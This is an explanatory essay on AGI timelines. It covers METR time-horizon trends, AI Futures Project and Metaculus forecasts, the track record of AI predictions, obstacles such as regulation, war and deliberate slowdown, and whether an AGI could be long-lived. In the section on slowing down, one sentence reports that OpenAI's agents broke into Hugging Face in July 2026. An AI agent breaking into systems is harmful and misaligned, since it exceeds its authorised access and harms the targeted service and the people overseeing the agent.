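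Errors in the horizons themselves have a fairly small effect on the date. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This could distort the doubling time as well.

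METR has also had trouble measuring long horizons. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just 5 of those; the times for the other 26 were estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, and a 167-hour horizon is about ten times that limit.

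### Why a month-long task is not AGI

A system with a 167-hour horizon could still be far from able to do most cognitive work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that nobody has fully specified, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

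METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. If an occupation's horizon is a hundredth of software's but grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind. With a doubling every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in that occupation more than two years later than in software.

The gap can be large even within AI research. In Naam's comparison with data from inside AI companies, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would move the date from March 2028 to about November 2029. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the delay could be longer.

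In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a more serious problem for the forecast than any doubt about the doubling time, because the trend line describes the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest.

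### When AI helps to build its successor

Extending a trend also assumes that the causes behind it stay much the same. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress should speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, people and AI systems both contribute to research, which increases effective compute. That produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to research.

Suppose AGI is four years away at the old pace of progress. If AI speeds up progress to 1.7 times that pace and the pace then stays constant, the wait falls to 28 months. If the pace starts at 1.7 times the old one and doubles every year, the wait falls to about 17 months. The four years are invented, but the example shows why a forecaster who includes this feedback can get a much earlier date from the same evidence.

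After the Automated Coder, when AI becomes more valuable to a company's coding than its human engineers, the model has two main milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), when AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

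TED-AI is the closest to AGI but is stricter, because an AGI only has to do most or all cognitive work as well as people do.

The original version used METR's time horizon to determine when an Automated Coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identified a serious weakness in that model, which is that changing just one of its 33 parameters could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters and gives about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

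In August the AI Futures Project switched to relying mainly on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, guessed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

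That date depends heavily on guesses about the present. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the uplift. Starting from that value would take 8.9 doublings and put the date in spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest an earlier date. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After correcting for one unusually strong model, the project calculated a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give November 2027 if Kokotajlo's other numbers stayed the same.

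The August update also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was overconfident.

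### The update of November 2026

The project's current forecasts are much earlier, and they replace the model's original dates, including Kokotajlo's late-2029 median for an Automated Coder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. For comparison, the median expert on the LEAP panel in spring gave a less demanding system about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2039.

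The main reason for the change was METR's assessment that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

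| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone |
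| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these six results depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so one mistake there could move most of them together. METR's range for the acceleration was wide, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly revised the model, but could not reach strong conclusions about where it had gone wrong.

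Some people who take METR's findings seriously still reject the date for TED-AI. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's report, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that it covers only the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything may require data from other fields, which could be slow to collect, and the report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration.

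In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it would set off runaway progress. Davidson thinks the report rules out the most pessimistic views, because a twofold speed-up without more computing would have been impossible if experiments were already a severe bottleneck. A shortage of computing could still slow progress later, when AI supplies so much research labour that there are too few chips to test its ideas.

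The project's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore better supported than its forecast for TED-AI. The first extends trends in AI research to a milestone in AI research, whereas the second also depends on the assumption that success in AI research will carry over to nearly all other cognitive work. For both dates, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

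### Metaculus

Prediction platforms combine the judgements of many people, who can use any of these methods or none. On Metaculus, one of the best known, users forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. Its main AGI question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send text, images and audio.
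- It assembles a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The model car condition makes this partly a question about robots. A system that did all the cognitive work in an economy would not count if it couldn't control a robot hand well enough to fit small parts together. None of the four conditions tests whether a system can run a project for a month, so a system could meet them all and still be poor at that.

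At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2031. That figure is two years old and is a poor guide to what users expect after the progress of 2026. The median shifts whenever users revise their forecasts, so a Metaculus date is of little use without the day it was looked up. Metaculus also can't score anyone on this question until a system meets the conditions, so its users' accuracy records come from other questions, many about events only months away.

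## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Nobody can fully assess a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but people have been making such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Narrower forecasts about AI can now be checked too. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic, but since 2025 the more common mistake has been to underestimate progress.

### Twenty years from 1965

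Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines still can't do all human work 41 years after that deadline. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing, but timing was the point of the forecast. A 2016 review by Open Philanthropy quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. It also cites a history of the field according to which most early researchers expected within a few years to find out how people think, which gave them a reason to expect thinking machines soon.

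*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably with one another, and both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The study also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', which might mean that AI researchers know nothing useful about the date.

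That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Their public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The study therefore hadn't shown that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else, though the correction doesn't show that they forecast it well.

Collections of public predictions may also make the early researchers look more overconfident than they were, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce a date. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted that whole survey as one prediction.

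In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is 24 years away, within the usual range of 15 to 25 years. A date that close attracts interest, but nobody can check it soon. However, the researchers' date for HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if forecasts always put AGI twenty years away.

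In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and a third author later examined five famous predictions in detail, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They found that experts were generally overconfident, that models did better than expert judgement, and that all kinds of predictions should be made with more uncertainty.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast scores on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

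Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since nobody knew whether this would last, Todd often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated how fast a low score can grow. A score of 2% that doubles every four months reaches 64% after 20 months, but someone who sees it gain two points in the first four months and expects it to keep growing at that rate will forecast 12%.

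Either mistake would affect forecasts for many tests at once. Ten benchmark forecasts that were all too low may therefore reflect a single error about the trend, which is weaker evidence than ten separate errors would be.

Another group mostly avoided the error. Around the end of 2024, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter, and forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores their forecasts.

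| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
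| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the figure Todd later gave for the end of 2026. So Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on which forecasters are included. Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, which is unusual even among AI researchers.

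Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. One participant, who graded their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This contrasts with the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use.

### The mathematics forecast

The least accurate recent forecast was about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the group's 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

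For a researcher who thought the chance was the same every year, a median about 29 years away implies roughly a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Other forecasters did only a little better. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. LEAP's median expert put it at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), even though the question also counted AI that only gave substantial help.

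*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI solved or helped people to solve within a few months, and the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. A single solved problem could have been luck, since events with a 4% or 10% chance do happen, but this many show that the forecasters had misjudged how good AI would become at mathematics in general. Todd, for example, had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

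### How close was "AI 2027"?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They have since graded it by comparing how fast various measures rose in reality and in the scenario. A rise that took ten months instead of the scenario's six counts as 60% of the scenario's pace.

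AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the developments it forecast for that date would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 75%, they would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027.

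The individual results were uneven. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The revenue forecasts were much better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario forecast revenue of $38 billion for its largest AI company, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened, and it greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

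The project's overall figure of 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them are about compute, so compute counts for nearly half of that result. The people who graded the predictions also wrote the scenario.

A bigger limitation is that the graded period ends before the most controversial part of the scenario, in which AI does the research and progress becomes extremely fast. Good forecasts of revenue and test scores in 2025 and 2026 are evidence that the forecasters understood the trend at that time, but they are much weaker evidence about a feedback loop that, in the scenario, had hardly begun by then.

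### Forecasts that were too fast

The website AI Forecast Ledger grades prominent predictions about AI. In its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), one of the five predictions settled by September had come true. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site marks all three predictions as misses.

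Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate, and a site that looks for the most attention-grabbing claims will find many rash ones. Marking forecasts as right or wrong also hides how wrong they were. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, so Amodei's prediction may have been about a year early for the leading companies. This fits Todd's finding that things company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

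Applying the same stretch to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. The stretch may be different for forecasts that look further ahead.

The fourth miss came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so hospitals could still have needed radiologists even if deep learning had outperformed them at reading scans.

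Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, notes that they were right. But superforecasters underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Both can be true because $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world economy, so AI revenue can beat every forecast for several years before it shows up clearly in national statistics.

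### Does this mean AGI will come sooner?

Forecasters underestimated AI on nearly every test, but this doesn't necessarily mean they expect AGI too late. In Epoch AI's results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected HLMI later did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance. Accuracy on the 2025 tests therefore didn't help in deciding whose date for HLMI to believe.

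One reason is that people can agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so another high score wouldn't necessarily change Erdil's mind.

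Benchmarks also tend to cover work that is easy to check, which is where reinforcement learning helps most. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve performance on messier work. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. If the abilities AI still lacks are hard to check, progress on them could be slow even if test scores rise quickly.

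The mathematics forecast itself supports this view. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected HLMI by 2047, and in the 2024 survey they expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until 2054. Together, these answers imply that mathematics would be one of the last things AI mastered. AI solved one such problem in 2026, while it was still making mistakes in routine office work that few employees would make. Researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics, but they also overestimated what else AI would be able to do by the time it was that good at it.

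Sceptics have often responded to a success by choosing a harder test. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved major mathematics problems. This is a fair criticism of anyone who once named mathematics as the decisive test and has since chosen another. It has less force against people who use a definition written in advance, such as LEAP's, which always required AI to do nearly all desk work.

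### How far to move a median year

The right adjustment to a forecast depends on what a person believed before. Suppose a reader's median forecast in 2025 was 2050, allowing eight years for AI to master work that a program can check, then 17 years for everything else. If the results of 2026 mean that the first part took about one year, the median moves to 2043.

The forecast date should move less if researchers were working on both parts at once, because the harder part would then have determined the date anyway. It should move more if AI that is good at mathematics and code speeds up research on everything else, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it does to some extent. Moving the date by five to ten years seems reasonable for this reader. Someone who starts from the LEAP panel's answers should move it less, because the panel had already seen the progress made up to May 2026.

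Readers whose median forecast for AGI was already around 2030 have little reason to change it because of the track record. Forecasters with similar views were roughly right about benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. They might still change their forecast because of direct evidence that AI is speeding up research, but they shouldn't also count that evidence as a forecasting surprise.

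The record also supports a wider range of dates around any median. Simon's date was at least 41 years too early, and the researchers' date for mathematics was about 28 years too late. Such a record doesn't justify giving AGI only a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, or only a 2% chance of arriving after 2060.

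## What could delay or prevent AGI even if it is feasible?

A forecast can be right about the technology and still be wrong about what happens, because people don't build everything they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, so cloning a person may well be feasible. But there is no credible report that anyone has done it. Many countries ban it, and few people would gain much from it.

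Chalmers argued that AI will arrive "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of motive and active prevention. A defeater could prevent AGI or only postpone it, but it wouldn't show that AGI can't be built. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2035, a three-year halt to all research before then would delay it to 2038.

Lack of motive currently looks like the least likely of these. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. Companies might still lose interest in a general system if narrower ones proved profitable enough.

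### Ten steps to 2043

The best-known attempt to quantify such obstacles is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly any human task, including physical ones, for about $25 an hour or less. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

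| Step | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Open |
| AI can learn new work fast enough | 40% | Largely met where a program can check the results |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Met for many tasks that AI can already do |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Under way |
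| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| Problems caused by AI don't derail it | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | Not derailed so far |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to about 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. No single step looks hopeless, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the product is so small because they are uncertain about each one.

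### The trouble with multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 95% give 60%. In 2016 Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages, given each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

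Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong mainly by failing to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well. After passing four stages, Trump was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. People also overlook other routes to the same result and hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 95% for fear of seeming overconfident.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is properly conditional on the earlier steps, so it would be unfair to dismiss an estimate just because it has ten steps. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted a remark from a separate discussion, in which a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered its top forecasters using the method all the time.

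In the online discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called their case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it assumes AGI needs too many separate things to go right. Unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, for example, so AGI might not need both good algorithms and a great deal of hardware. Christiano also argued that automating research would bring AGI much closer, because an AI that could do research would help with algorithms, running costs and robots.

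Steps with a common cause tend to succeed or fail together. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance that both happen is 25%. If a single breakthrough would bring about both, and neither could happen without it, the chance is 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had taken this into account. Their probabilities for some later steps would have been far lower if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier ones. They also agreed that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could speed up progress enormously. But they gave affordable running costs only a 16% chance, even assuming that someone had already invented the algorithms and found a fast way to train them, and that estimate seems to reflect little of this acceleration.

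The list also leaves out surprises that could bring AGI sooner. If there were a 5% chance that one of these, such as a government crash programme, would produce transformative AGI by 2043 without all ten steps, the total probability would be above 5%, more than twelve times the published figure.

### What has happened since 2023

None of the ten steps is beyond doubt, but learning speed and running costs look much more promising than they did.

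On learning speed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrasted board games with the physical world. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate the board and tell who has won. An AI swimming instructor can't be trained that way because it would need to practice with real children. Reinforcement learning has since produced extraordinary results in mathematics and software, where computers can also check the answers. Those results settle the question of learning speed in those fields, but not for physical work such as teaching swimming.

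The low figure for running costs came from a belief that hardware and software together would have to improve at least 100,000-fold on existing cost-efficiency, or on the brain's efficiency. Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen AI experiments more efficiently than human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. This makes the general worry that machine thinking would cost more than human thinking look much weaker, though a system that could do everything might be far more expensive to run.

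Treating both steps as met and keeping every other number raises the estimate from 0.4% to 6%. Leaving out the step about robots, which AGI as defined here doesn't need, raises it to 10%. This still isn't a good forecast of AGI, because the other numbers are also from 2023, but it shows how much of the original estimate came from two judgements that now look wrong.

The estimates for the five possible interruptions are less outdated, since most of the period they cover is still to come. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding all five until 2043 has risen only from 38% to about 45%.

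### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of AI-caused trouble that could delay AGI. Martin lists the break-in among the reasons public opinion shifted. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to improve the best models more slowly, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

Martin thinks the companies are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic can gain a lead by carrying on if OpenAI slows down, and it falls behind by slowing down if OpenAI carries on. Each company therefore has a reason to continue whatever the other does, even if they would both prefer to slow down together. Investors add to the pressure, and AI shares fell after the September announcements.

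The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had this problem in mind. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Building the tools to slow AI development may be very hard. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. One likely reason is that satellites can spot missile silos but cannot easily distinguish a data centre training a new model from one serving customers. Limits on compute are also becoming less effective as better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips.

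OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic and OpenAI show signs of restraint. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest models, and that some want to stop training new ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

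A company could build an AGI but keep it for internal use, where it would continue to speed up research. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, and the Metaculus question requires a public announcement, so an AGI kept secret would not count in either forecast.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no US law stops a company from building AGI. The most direct proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. An AGI might fall under the ban even if it were no better than a person at most things.

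*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less drastic proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to slowing development itself, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which could be too late on the shortest AGI timelines.

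Congress has not moved quickly on AI bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. AI companies' support for regulation also has limits. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

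The government can act without Congress to some extent. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval rule in effect formalizes what the Trump administration already does, and a White House task force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Audits and approvals seem more likely to delay AGI by months than by decades. A strict American ban could delay it longer, but developers elsewhere could continue, so the delay would depend on how far behind they were and whether their governments joined the ban.

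### War, chips and money

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that war would stop transformative AGI from arriving by 2043 if it were otherwise on track. Their main concern was Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. An invasion could cut off the supply of new chips for years, though companies could keep using the ones they already had.

The 30% may be too high even if the estimated chance of war is not. A world on track for transformative AGI would have expanded chip production enormously, probably with many of the new factories outside Taiwan, so losing Taiwan's factories would do less damage. Silver had the same difficulty imagining a later stage in a world where the earlier stages have gone well.

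The estimate for a depression was only 5%. An economic slump would reduce spending on chips and experiments, but existing algorithms would remain and some data centres would keep running. Halving the pace of progress for four years would delay AGI by two years. The risk may have grown since 2023, because AI investment is now a large enough part of the US economy that a collapse in AI spending could help cause a slump.

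Timelines affect how much these risks matter. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 30% risk of war is about 1.8% a year, or 5% over three years. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 therefore has much less reason to worry about war delaying it than someone who expects it in the 2040s. A short timeline doesn't reduce the risk of deliberate prevention in the same way, because governments are more likely to intervene when AGI seems close.

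### Timelines that assume no interruption

Many published dates leave out some or all of these events.

| Forecast | How it treats interruptions |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Assumes science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts' HLMI question | Assumes science continues without major disruption |
| Extrapolated time horizons | Assume the trend continues |
| AI Futures Project | Assumes nobody deliberately slows development by much |
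| Davidson's count of years without AGI | Treats interruptions as about as common as in the past |
| LEAP's overall probability | Includes them |
| Metaculus | Includes them |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Gives a 62% chance that at least one derails AGI by 2043 |

Two forecasters can publish different probabilities for AGI and still agree, if only one of them allows for the risk of interruptions. Suppose Maya gives AGI a 60% chance by 2043 if nothing interrupts progress, and Tom gives it a 40% chance with possible interruptions included. If both see a one-in-three chance of an interruption that would push AGI past 2043, their forecasts match, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%.

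This may explain part of the gap between AI Impacts' date of 2047 for HLMI and the date of about 2057 implied by the LEAP panel's answers, which is otherwise odd because HLMI is the harder milestone. It can't explain much of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A deliberate slowdown could reduce a 50% chance to the LEAP experts' 20% only if it had a 60% chance of stopping an otherwise successful project within about 14 months and then lasted until the end of 2039. Most of that disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve if nobody stops it.

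## Why do claims about an AGI's lifespan depend on whether it can exist?

Anything that lowers the chance of AGI, such as a war or a ban, also lowers the chance that a long-lived AGI will ever exist. The relation is:

P(long-lived AGI) = P(AGI) × P(long-lived, given AGI)

"Long-lived" here means lasting at least a thousand years. P(long-lived, given AGI) is the chance that an AGI lasts that long, counting only the futures in which someone builds one.

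People can copy software and replace worn chips, which supports the claim that an AGI would be ageless if one existed, but can't show that one will exist. If any AGI would have a 90% chance of lasting, the chance of a long-lived AGI is 72% if AGI is 80% likely to arrive, and 9% if it is 10% likely.

### Can the conditional claim stand alone?

Logic textbooks usually count "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. On that reading, if nobody ever builds an AGI, then "if people build an AGI, it will last a thousand years" is true, and so is "if people build an AGI, it will fail within a week." People who disagree about an AGI's lifespan must be making a stronger claim, that an AGI would or wouldn't last if it came about in one of the ways it realistically could.

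That stronger claim can be true only if an AGI could exist. On the usual definition, P(long-lived, given AGI) is the chance of a long-lived AGI divided by the chance of any AGI. If AGI is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Similarly, there is no fact about how soon the bearings of a perpetual-motion machine would wear out, because there is no way to build one. So even the modest claim that an AGI would be ageless assumes that AGI is possible in principle, though not that it is feasible or likely.

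*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that if AGI is built, it would be possible to preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursued those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's major powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

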